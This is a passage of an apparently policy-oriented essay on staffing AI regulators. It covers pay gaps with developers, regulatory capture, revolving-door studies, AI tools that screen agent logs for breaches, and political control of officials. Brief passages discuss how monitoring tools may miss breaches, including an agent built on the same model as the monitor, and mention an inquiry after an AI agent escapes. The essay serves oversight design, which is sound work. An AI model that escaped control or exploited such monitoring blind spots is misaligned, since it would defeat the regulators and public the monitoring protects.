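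Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and that companies may not know how to comply. One team could delay a release over a test result that another team would accept. Supervisors could also block useful products out of excessive caution, or go easy on a company they have come to identify with. Examining the same subject at every developer at once would expose some of this inconsistency. Bank supervisors turned to such examinations after the 2008 financial crisis, because studying each bank separately had led them to neglect the risks that banks posed to one another. The regulator could also require a second team to review any decision to delay a release, and give the developer written reasons. The staffing calculation doesn't include the time these measures would take.

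Giving officials access to a developer's secrets creates another target for thieves. A stolen copy of a model's weights could do more harm than the safety problem the supervisors were looking for. Officials can reduce this risk by testing the model on the developer's premises without taking a copy. But they then rely on the developer's computers and need a way to confirm that they are testing the right model. Testing on the regulator's own computers avoids this problem but requires very good security. Gardhouse and colleagues note that commercial cloud services may be unsuitable for such work, and that the AI Office has not made clear where it will get its computing power.

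### AI tools and a small staff

Software already does some supervisory work that no human staff could manage. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers under a public regulator's supervision, uses software to search reports of every trade in US securities for signs of manipulation. This works because the reports follow a standard format. An AI agent's logs are much less uniform, but a language model can read them.

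Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a month, and 100 of these involve a serious breach. If an official can review 1,000 records a month, reading everything would take 1,000 officials. An AI tool that caught 90 of the breaches and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless tasks would leave about 10,000 records to review, enough work for ten people. Five such developers would require 50 people. If the tool wrongly flagged 2 per cent, the regulator would need 100 people for the five developers, and if it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent, it would need five or six. A small regulator therefore needs a tool with few false alarms as well as one that catches most breaches.

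The ten missed breaches are more worrying, because the regulator would struggle to find them among about 990,000 unflagged records. If officials read 1,000 of those records at random, they would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one breach. The regulator would do better to plant fake breaches in the logs and count how many the tool catches. If it caught 180 out of 200, the regulator could estimate its success rate at 90 per cent, give or take about 4 points. This estimate would hold only for breaches similar to the ones people had invented for the test.

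Tools would save fewer staff than the example suggests, since reading logs is only part of the job. If they halved the specialist work on each model but required 15 more computing staff, the total in the sum would fall only from 198 to 180. If they also let each standing team shrink from 15 people to 10, it would fall to 150. The main benefit would be that officials could check far more of what a developer does. But developers will also use AI to do more work, so the volume of records will probably keep growing.

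The regulator would also depend on the tool's developer. The most capable models come from the companies the regulator supervises, which can raise the price, change the model without warning or withdraw access. A model may miss the kinds of mistake it makes itself when it reads the logs of an agent built on the same model. Using one developer's service to read another's records could expose trade secrets.

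An open-weight model avoids some of these problems because the regulator can download it and run it on its own computers. Such models are usually less capable than the best private ones, so they may miss more. The regulator could also have models from two developers read the same records and send any disagreement to a human expert, though both models might miss the same breach. It would still need enough people to carry out its most important examinations without these tools, because a developer under investigation might be supplying them.

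## Hiring, pay and capture

A regulator that wants to check a frontier model without the developer's help has to recruit from a field where developers pay far more than governments. If it cannot hire and keep skilled people, premise 3 fails, because nobody at the regulator can understand the facts. If its staff expect to work for a developer next, or have come to share developers' outlook, premise 4 is also in doubt.

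### Pay in government and at the developers

In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) compares American federal pay caps with median pay at AI companies, using data from the pay website Levels.fyi.

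| Employer | Annual pay | Who earns it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 | Posts advertised in 2025 |
| AISI | Up to about $195,000 | Staff below senior leaders, 2026 |
| US government, general scale | Up to $195,200 | Nearly all technical staff, 2025 |
| US government, executive scale | Up to $250,600 | A few senior posts, 2025 |
| AI companies | Median above $500,000 | Software engineers |

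The median engineer at an AI company therefore earns at least two and a half times AISI's maximum and four times the AI Office's. Transformer reports that top technical staff can easily earn millions, and a few earn hundreds of millions. No government will match that, but a regulator can probably do without the most expensive researchers. It takes a good evaluator to notice that a developer tested its safeguard on the same wording used to train it, but not someone who could have built the model.

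Shares can matter more than salary when governments recruit AI experts. Officials who oversee a company generally have to sell their stake in it, and Mahmood lists this among the reasons experts avoid the American government. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company's value has risen from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion, 225 times as much. An early investor would have gained less than that because the company has issued new shares.

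### Why London hired faster than Brussels

Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser at the AI Office closed in December 2024. Nine months later the post was still empty, and the safety unit had no permanent head. By then AISI, founded only a few months before the AI Office, had about 90 technical staff. People were evidently not drawn by legal power, since only the AI Office had a law to enforce. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

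Transformer's interviews suggest several reasons. AISI can pay more than usual civil-service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and needs people willing to live in Brussels. Its hiring takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. AISI also started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and its founders deliberately kept it free of much civil-service procedure.

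All of these differed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But pay is not the whole explanation. The general US federal pay cap is almost identical to AISI's maximum, yet CAISI has fewer than a third as many technical staff as AISI. Its budget is an obvious reason, since paying 100 people $195,000 each would cost $19.5 million a year, nearly twice its appropriation.

Slow hiring leaves more posts empty when people leave quickly. Many of AISI's staff have turned down packages worth millions to do what some of them call a "tour of duty". Suppose specialists stay two years and the regulator starts looking for a replacement only when one leaves. If hiring takes nine months, each post is empty 27 per cent of the time. If it takes three months, each is empty 11 per cent of the time. Across the 60 specialist posts in the earlier staffing calculation, the faster hiring would cut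 vacancies from 16 to seven with no change in pay.

AISI also offers work that is hard to find elsewhere. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, joined it after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and now leads a team that tries to break models' safeguards. The AI Office's citizenship rule would have excluded him. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts widely cited them. If developers withhold their next models, AISI will lose the chance to test them and a reason for good people to join.

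### Special pay scales, fees and secondments

American financial regulators have faced a milder version of the same problem. In 1989, after the collapse of the thrifts, Congress let the federal banking regulators set their own pay outside the general federal scale. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, similar freedom in 2002. These agencies still pay less than Wall Street, but they can offer specialists such as derivatives experts more than the general scale allows.

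An AI regulator could do this for specialists alone. Paying each of the 60 specialists in the staffing calculation another €300,000 a year would roughly close the gap between AISI's maximum pay and the median at AI companies. It would add €18 million to the €40 million annual cost of all 198 staff, so each of the five developers would pay €11.6 million a year instead of €8 million. That is a small amount for companies of this size. It would be harder to persuade a legislature to let specialists earn more than the minister.

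Existing American rules give agencies a little room to raise pay and hire faster. Mahmood explains that bonuses can raise an ordinary federal employee's total pay to $250,600, and that the government's personnel office can exempt posts from that limit if it considers them critical. The office has also authorised agencies to skip much of the usual selection procedure for technical AI posts through 2028, which speeds up the choice between applicants but does not attract more of them.

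Fees charged to developers would pay for higher salaries, but GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, lists fees from regulated firms among the risks to a regulator's independence. The risk is greatest when a firm can choose its regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, for the Office of Thrift Supervision, taking its fees with it. A developer that sells in Europe cannot switch to a different AI Office, but it could withdraw its models. In the example, an office that lost one of its five payers would lose the money for 40 people's salaries.

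Developers that pay fees may also expect faster decisions. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel observes that as the American medicines regulator came to depend on companies' fees, it approved drugs faster and more approved drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons. This does not prove that the fees caused the withdrawals. A legislature can reduce both risks by fixing the total in advance, dividing it among developers by a formula, and making each one pay its share whatever the regulator decides.

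Short terms of service are the third remedy. The US Tech Force places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, in cohorts of 1,000, and received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Few of those people could evaluate a frontier model, but their interest suggests that many technologists would consider temporary government work. Mahmood also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This might suit a defence department that wants help using AI, but it would be a poor fit for a regulator, because reservists who work for a developer would be examining their own company or its competitors.

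Officials seconded from a developer have much the same conflict of interest as officials who might later join one, but theirs is certain because they are due to return. Universities are a safer source, and a federal scheme already lets agencies borrow university staff and share the cost.

### Material and cultural capture

GAO defines capture as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of those interests' actions. Material capture works through money, jobs or other benefits. In cultural capture, officials come to share the values of the people they oversee, respect their status or want to protect the relationship, and so judge them less objectively. This can happen without anyone offering the officials anything, and they may believe they are being fair.

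Von Knebel adds capture through information, in which officials depend on evidence the company has selected. A regulator with too few staff is especially vulnerable to this, so understaffing can lead to capture as well as missed breaches.

Capture can lead to strict rules as well as lenient ones. A large developer might welcome expensive tests that a new rival could not afford. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 claim that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general law, such as liability for harm. That would remove the agency that developers could capture, but courts usually act only after harm has occurred.

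Capture also varies in degree. Von Knebel borrows a distinction between strong and weak capture from the scholars Carpenter and Moss. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would. Under weak capture, regulation is less useful than it could be, but the regulator can still be effective.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Economists make two opposing predictions about officials who later move to industry. An official may go easy on a possible employer in the hope of a job, or may work harder and enforce more strictly, because employers will pay for someone who has shown that they know the rules.

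Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 34,000 online career profiles of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More officials left for the private sector when and where regulators were imposing many severe penalties. If officials traded leniency for jobs, fewer should have left. The result fits the second prediction, or a variant in which officials gain from complicated rules because banks then need people who understand them. But the data match careers with a state's total enforcement, not with individual officials' decisions. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence somewhat naive and say it cannot rule out favours in particular cases.

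The retention figures are more worrying for AI oversight. About 88 per cent of people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. The best-educated staff left soonest, and departures rose during economic booms.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. Thirty-one per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The paper measured the toughness of enforcement by the damages the SEC won, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

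SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers while at the SEC. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm with a middling level of this specialisation, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. But some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

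The study covers only cases the SEC filed, so it cannot detect a lawyer who did a company the larger favour of never charging it. It also leaves out the SEC's leaders. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC get more business when the SEC is strict, but AI developers gain nothing from a strict supervisor.

The best evidence that officials favour firms that might hire them comes from patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than a million American patent applications. The patent office assigns applications almost at random among the examiners in a technical field, so an examiner cannot simply pick a friendly firm's best ones. Examiners who left for private practice had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They had also granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more to other firms in the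 same ZIP code, which were also plausible employers.

Tabakovic and Wollmann then tested whether the examiners merely liked certain firms. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed did not. The patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests the inventions were weaker.

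SEC lawyers and patent examiners probably behaved differently because of who could see their work. An SEC lawyer conducts a public case against an opponent who may later want to hire him, and a weak effort would make him look unskilled. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people check. AI supervision is more like patent examination, because officials decide in confidence which logs to request and which explanations to accept, and a lenient choice leaves little evidence. The AI boom increases the temptation to be lenient, since firms are hiring and the pay gap is much wider than the one facing patent examiners, who could raise their pay from about $104,000 to $160,000 by leaving.

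Even mild leniency could weaken deterrence. If it cut the 36 per cent chance of discovery in the deterrence example by 15 per cent, the chance would fall to about 31 per cent, too low to deter the breach. The 15 per cent figure was chosen only because it is near the middle of the patent result.

### The Beim report

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had skilled supervisors with good access to the largest American banks, but they failed to stop the banks' most dangerous behaviour. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Beim interviewed staff and wrote a confidential report that later became public.

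Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Staff looked for consensus, which softened strong findings and left nobody clearly responsible for decisions. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Beim advised hiring expert examiners who would speak up and encouraging them when they did, even if some proved disruptive.

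Hiring experts does not by itself ensure effective oversight. In 2011 the New York Fed hired the lawyer Carmen Segarra as an expert examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, then fired her after seven months. She said it fired her for refusing to change a critical finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without a trial.

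Beim's evidence came from interviews after the crisis, when people look for explanations, and it does not measure how much deference contributed to the crisis. It is also consistent with Hirtle and colleagues' finding that banks with more supervision had fewer bad loans, because deferential supervisors may still improve a bank's record-keeping and lending while avoiding a confrontation over its most profitable business.

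The same thing could happen at an AI developer, even with good intentions. A supervision team would meet the company's safety staff every week and probably come to like them. If a harsh finding might weaken the safety staff in an argument with executives, the team could be tempted to raise it informally instead of recording it.

### What the safeguards cost

Regulators can limit capture, but most methods use up some of the expertise they are short of.

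Rotation moves officials to a different company before they grow too close to one. The Federal Reserve and the OCC allow for this every five years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. If an official needs a year to learn how a company works, that takes up a fifth of a five-year rotation. A specialist who leaves government after two years will never be rotated, so an AI regulator should apply the rule mainly to team leaders, who are likely to stay longer and have more influence. Working from the regulator's own offices also reduces daily contact with the company, but the OCC abandoned a plan to move its staff out of large banks' offices because it was impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

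Cooling-off periods stop officials from taking certain jobs for a time after they leave. A one-year rule barred Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, from appearing before the agency for his new law firm's clients, but POGO, a watchdog group, points out that he could still advise the firm behind the scenes. Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted a stronger rule that would ban officials from ever working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS.

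A ban on joining developers after leaving the regulator would deter many specialists from applying. An AISI specialist on $195,000 who could earn $500,000 at a developer would forgo about $305,000 for each year of the ban if he found other work at his old salary, and much more if he found none. A ban covering only the company he supervised would deter fewer people, but the patent study suggests that officials also favour other possible employers. The regulator could instead pay leavers their salary during the ban. If 20 specialists left each year on $195,000, paying them for a one-year ban would cost $3.9 million annually.

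Comparing the same safeguard across every developer can expose favouritism and inconsistency. But it leaves specialists less time to learn any one company in depth, and it cannot reveal a weakness that every team has overlooked.

Peer review can catch that kind of mistake if the reviewers are independent and have time. At the patent office, a supervisor must approve every junior examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a rubber stamp, because supervisors are busy and the office rewards output. If a regulator has four biologists, the only suitable reviewers for one biologist's work may be the three colleagues who sit beside him. Reviewers from a foreign AI institute would be more independent, but the developer would have to trust another government with its secrets.

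Keeping better records is a cheaper way to guard against capture. GAO found that the OCC did not require its teams to document the internal discussions behind important decisions, and made them delete drafts of some key documents. An AI regulator could keep the drafts and record who disagreed. It could also ask departing staff where they are going. According to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’ related to documentation of bank examiners’ findings* (2020), the FDIC did not ask, which made it harder to know whose past work to re-examine. If 20 specialists left an AI regulator each year and a colleague spent two weeks reviewing each one's recent decisions, the reviews would take about one full-time post and, unlike a ban, would not deter honest applicants.

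### A small field that the developers dominate

Bank regulators can recruit from thousands of banks, and from accountants and lawyers who have never worked for the largest ones. Most people with experience of frontier models gained it at a handful of developers, or in research groups that use the developers' money or models. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, another senior hire, came from Google DeepMind. The AI Office's safety unit has also hired from Google.

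A regulator that refused to hire people from AI developers would lose much of the knowledge it needs. It can instead bar them from work involving their former employers, but this can leave a small team short of staff. If 60 specialists came in equal numbers from five developers, 48 could still examine each one. But if six of the regulator's ten biologists came from the same developer, only four could examine it, and many of the other six would leave government before a two-year bar ended.

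Past employment may matter less than people fear. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. AISI employs many people who used to work for developers, and it reports major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is encouraging, although companies often welcome such findings because they can fix the faults before someone exploits them. Advising a minister to stop a profitable release would be a much harder test of independence.

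Developers' influence on how the whole field thinks is harder to address than any one regulator's past employment. People who have spent years building frontier models may disagree strongly about how to test them but still all assume that someone will build the next one soon. They are therefore more likely to ask how to make a release safer than whether it should happen. The SEC shows how narrow a regulator's recruitment can become. ProMarket reports that in January 2020 none of the upper or middle managers in the SEC's enforcement division had worked for the lawyers who represent shareholders against companies, although those lawyers pursue many of the same frauds.

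Adding a few outsiders may achieve little. The expert group that wrote the EU's early ethics guidelines for AI had 52 members, four of them ethicists, and von Knebel recounts that it dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. An AI regulator would do better to give outsiders responsibility for particular decisions. A biologist from a public health laboratory could set the pass mark for a model's biology test, and an air accident investigator could lead the inquiry after an AI agent escapes. Both would need an engineer who used to work for a developer to tell them which logs exist, but they could publish their findings without that engineer's approval.

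## How politicians control career civil servants

A regulator still answers to politicians even if its staff resist the companies' influence. Premise 4 therefore also depends on how presidents, ministers and legislatures control officials, and how that control affects the officials' work. Political scientists study this as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out but has different interests and knowledge. Most of their evidence comes from the United States.

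It is surprising that politicians have any control over career civil servants. In 2004 the US federal government had about 3,200 presidential appointees and 2.7 million civilian employees, or one appointee for every 840 employees. Most of the others were career civil servants, who get their jobs on merit and keep them when governments change. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), compared a politician facing his trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. He thought officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. New ministers also learn about their departments mainly from these officials.

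In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen built a theory of budgets on the same advantage. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest budget he can get, that only the bureau knows what its services cost, and that it can offer the legislature a fixed package to accept or refuse. Suppose an inspection costs €60,000. The legislature values the first inspection of the year at €100,000 and each further one at €1,000 less than the last. If it knew the cost, it would buy 40 inspections, for a net gain of €820,000. But the bureau can offer 80 inspections for €4.8 million, or none. The package is worth €4.84 million to the legislature, so it accepts and gains only €40,000.

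The result depends on who makes the offer. Miller and Moe objected that a legislature can hide how much it wants a service. In the example, the legislature could make the bureau name a price per inspection and then decide how many to buy. If the bureau named a price above €60,000, it would lose so many orders that its budget would shrink, so it would do best to name the true cost. The legislature would then buy 40 inspections without having studied the bureau's accounts. Politicians can thus partly make up for what they don't know by setting the terms on which they deal with officials.

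### Appointments and budgets

Politicians can redirect an agency most quickly by replacing its head. The head decides which cases go forward, whom to promote and which proposals to sign, and can stop a prosecution despite knowing less about it than the lawyer who prepared it. The power to remove agency heads affects their decisions even when nobody uses it, because a head who wants to keep the job will try to guess what the president or minister wants.

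Presidents make some appointments to reward supporters rather than to control agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was widely criticised, had two to three times as many political appointees as other agencies of its size, according to Lewis's *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2009). An appointee who got the job for working on a campaign may be loyal to the president but unable to make the agency do what the president wants.

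Budgets give politicians less precise control. A cut will restrain an agency that enforces the law too eagerly, but it will make a lax agency laxer. More money may not help either. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors and sends 30 to the most dangerous sites. If the legislature pays for another 50 and the agency divides its staff as before, only 15 of the new inspectors will go to those sites. If the budget instead required at least 50 of the original 100 to work there, those sites would gain 20 inspectors at no extra cost. But the legislature would have to know which sites are dangerous and keep the requirement up to date.

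### Procedures fixed in advance

*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, begins with the difficulty of correcting an agency after it has acted. Suppose the legislature wants a policy of 0 on some scale, the president wants 10, and they compromise on a law that sets it at 5. The agency then interprets the law so that the policy becomes 8. The legislature would like to pass a bill restoring the compromise, but the president prefers 8 and would veto it. The agency can choose any policy between 0 and 10, because every correction would leave either the legislature or the president worse off.

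The politicians who pass a law therefore have a reason to settle in advance how the agency will make decisions. They can require it to announce a proposed rule, publish its evidence, invite comments and answer them. This gives politicians time to object before a decision is final, and it lets the groups that wanted the law take part in applying it. Politicians can also choose who bears the burden of proof. American law puts it on drug companies, but under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already on sale posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Equally skilled officials will restrict far fewer products when the burden of proof is on the agency.

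McCubbins, Noll and Weingast call this stacking the deck. If it works, an agency keeps favouring the groups its founders meant to help, even after the founders have stopped paying attention. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the claim on a reform of how Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays doctors. The agency that ran Medicare responded more to comments from doctors who expected lower fees than to comments from those the reform was meant to benefit. People probably argue harder when they are about to lose income than when they might gain some. Inviting comments did not favour the doctors Congress meant to help, though Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means.

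Procedures also take up staff time. If a proposed rule attracts 2,000 comments and each takes an hour to read and answer, the work will occupy one official for more than a year. If a legislature imposes many such duties to steer a small agency's decisions, the agency may make very few rules of any kind.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Politicians can also check what officials have done. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations of their wishes. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and organised groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. Legislators then step in when somebody complains.

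McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight only because scholars were looking for "police patrols", in which legislators search agency decisions for problems themselves, and overlooking "fire alarms", in which legislators respond to complaints from the people affected. A legislator on patrol spends much of his time on decisions that trouble nobody, and may still miss the ones that hurt his supporters. With fire alarms, the people affected do most of the searching at their own expense, and the legislator gets the credit for helping them.

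Relying on complaints can save a lot of staff time. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, 100 of them bad in the sense that they go against the legislature's wishes, and a committee's staff can review 50. If the staff choose at random, they will find about five bad decisions. Now suppose affected groups complain about 50 of the bad decisions and 150 good ones they dislike. If the staff review 50 of these 200 complaints, they will find 12 or 13 bad decisions. If complaining costs enough to discourage all but 25 of the unfounded complaints, the same 50 reviews will find about 33. But the cost may also deter people who have a good case and little money.

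Oversight that relies on complaints also requires legislators to act on them. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much less about why individual legislators intervene in agencies' decisions than about the procedures that allow them to. Scholars also disagree about how much oversight achieves. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two groups. One assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other assumes that oversight prevents this. Which group is right depends on whether legislators can tell a sound complaint from a self-serving one.

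Legislators patrol agencies more than the fire-alarm theory might suggest. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress's structure is poorly suited to the task.

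Patrols are necessary where nobody outside knows enough to complain. If a supervisor goes easy on a company by not asking for a damaging file, the company will keep quiet, and the people at risk will not know that the file exists. A factory owner who thinks a fine is unfair will protest, so a legislature that relied on complaints would hear mostly about officials who were too strict.

### When to let officials decide

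Some people want officials to have almost nothing to decide. McCubbins traces this view in America to the followers of Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Congress to write specific laws because they thought officials with wide discretion would end up making the law themselves. But legislators would then have to write detailed rules for circumstances they do not understand.

The standard model of delegation describes the trade-off between these two dangers. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed a version of it for Congress in *Delegating Powers* (1999). Suppose a minister and an official care about how strictly a safety rule works in practice. The outcome is the chosen policy plus a shock, such as how dangerous some new machinery turns out to be. The shock is equally likely to take any value between −R and R, and only the official sees it before choosing a policy. The minister wants an outcome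 of 0 and the official wants b. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and their goal, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1.

If the minister delegates, the official cancels out the shock and produces an outcome of exactly b, so the minister's loss is b². If the minister decides without knowing the shock, his best policy is 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and his average loss is the average of the shock's square, which is R²/3 because the shock is spread evenly between −R and R. He should therefore delegate if b² is less than R²/3, which means b is less than about 0.58R.

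When R is 3, the minister loses 3 if he decides in ignorance. He should delegate to an official who wants 1, because he would then lose only 1, but not to one who wants 2, because he would then lose 4. The cutoff is an official who wants about 1.73.

The minister can also delegate within limits, by letting the official choose any policy between −D and D. For limits up to R − b, the minister's average loss is

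((R − D)³ ÷ 3 + D × b²) ÷ R

Widening the limits slightly lets the official correct more of the large shocks, which reduces the minister's loss by an amount proportional to (R − D)². It also lets him pull more outcomes to his own goal, which increases the loss by an amount proportional to b². The minister should widen the limits until the two effects are equal, which happens when D = R − b. This gives the rule that closer allies should get more discretion. The table gives the results when R is 3.

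| What the official wants (b) | Minister's loss if the official has full discretion | Minister's loss if he decides alone | Best limit (D) | Minister's loss with the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the legislature limits the official's discretion, it gains by delegating even to the official who wants 2. Greater uncertainty also favours delegation. If R doubles to 6, the legislature loses 12 by deciding in ignorance, but only 9 by giving full discretion to an official who wants 3. Legislatures therefore have most reason to delegate on technical subjects that they understand poorly.

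The rule about allies holds only among people who are equally well informed. A loyal appointee who wants what the minister wants but cannot see the shock leaves the minister with a loss of 3, the same as if he had decided alone, while a knowledgeable official whose preferred outcome is 1 leaves him with a loss of only 1. The minister also has to know what the official wants, and an ambitious official has a reason to hide it until he has been given discretion.

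### Why officials learn their subject

The delegation model assumes that the official is already an expert. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why he would become one. Much of what a good official knows, such as how his agency keeps its records and how its policy process works, is of little use to any other employer. He has to put in the work to learn it, and then depends on politicians to let him stay and use it.

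Control can discourage learning, as the same example shows. If the official who wants 1 when R is 3 had full discretion, knowing the shock would reduce his own average loss by 3 a year. That reduction falls to 2.56 if the minister limits him to policies between −2 and 2, and to 1.44 if the limits are −1 and 1. With no discretion it is zero, since he cannot act on what he knows.

Suppose learning the subject takes the official a one-time effort of 4, and he expects to stay for two years. With limits of 2, the knowledge is worth about 5.1 to him over the two years, so he learns. Now suppose the minister wrongly believes that the official wants 2, and so sets the limits at 1. The knowledge is then worth only 2.9, so the official doesn't learn. He chooses a policy of 1 without seeing the shock, and the minister's loss is 4, which is more than if the minister had decided everything himself. If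 the official had learned the subject anyway, the minister's mistake would only have raised his loss from 0.78 to 1.22.

Job security matters for the same reason. With limits of 2, the official learns only if he has at least a 57 per cent chance of keeping his job for the second year. A government that often replaces its officials can therefore lose expertise even if their replacements are equally able.

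Gailmard and Patty's own model measures losses by distance instead of its square, and it includes pay and what happens after an official leaves. Its officials are either zealots, who care about policy, or slackers, who care only about pay and how much effort they must make. Private employers pay more than the government, and the government cannot pay extra for expertise, so slackers never become experts and leave as soon as they can. Zealots become experts and stay if the legislature rewards them with enough discretion.

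The legislature can end up with either officials who follow simple instructions, learn little and leave early, or experts with policy aims of their own. It cannot have experts who will neutrally carry out whatever it wants, because only people who care how policy turns out are willing to become experts. A legislature that wants expertise therefore has to accept some disagreement with its staff.

No official becomes an expert if jobs are too insecure, if government pay is too far below private pay, if expertise is too hard to acquire, or if officials and legislators disagree so strongly that the legislature will not risk giving officials discretion. The same is true if nearly every recruit is a zealot, because an official who can count on an equally committed successor has less reason to stay and do the work.

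This argument is theoretical and covers only part of what an AI regulator needs to know. A specialist who can test a model for hidden abilities can sell that skill to any developer, so he has a reason to acquire it whatever his minister allows. The argument applies better to knowledge that only a regulator can use, such as how one developer's logs relate to each other or what a court will accept as proof of a breach. Such knowledge takes time to acquire, and private employers pay little for it.

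### What happens when the leaders change

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven American agencies during the last years of Jimmy Carter's presidency and the first years of Ronald Reagan's, looking for changes after political events. For example, if an agency that had been filing 100 cases a month filed only 60 soon after a new head arrived, while its budget and the law stayed the same, the new head would be the most likely cause.

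All seven agencies responded to politicians. Appointments were the most important means of control, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations. These findings are good evidence against Weber's fear that politicians cannot control officials. But Reagan wanted much less regulation than Carter had, so appointments may have been at their most powerful in this period. Staff may also have been responding partly to the election itself. And we cannot tell from a change in the number of cases whether the agency chose better ones.

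Officials can also resist political control. In a 1988 study of how the Environmental Protection Agency enforced clean-air law, Wood found that an agency with ample resources and zealous staff could even move in the opposite direction from the one politicians wanted. Wood and Waterman thought researchers should next ask what makes control easier or harder. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, which used data on more than 1,000 public organisations, reports that researchers had made little progress on this question, probably because it requires so much data.

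### Do appointees run programmes worse?

Control over an agency is of limited use if the people who exercise it manage the agency badly. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career officials. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which founded the American merit system.

Lewis used scores from 0 to 100 that George W. Bush's administration gave to 614 programmes. The scores came from 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions that budget officials and the agencies answered about each programme. A programme's results counted for half of its score, and its purpose, planning and management for the other half. The table compares the heads of the bureaus that ran the programmes. The Senior Executive Service is a corps of senior managers, most of them career officials but some appointees.

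| | Career managers | Appointees in the Senior Executive Service | Appointees confirmed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bureau chiefs | 25% | 11% | 62% |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Had managed in the private or non-profit sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |
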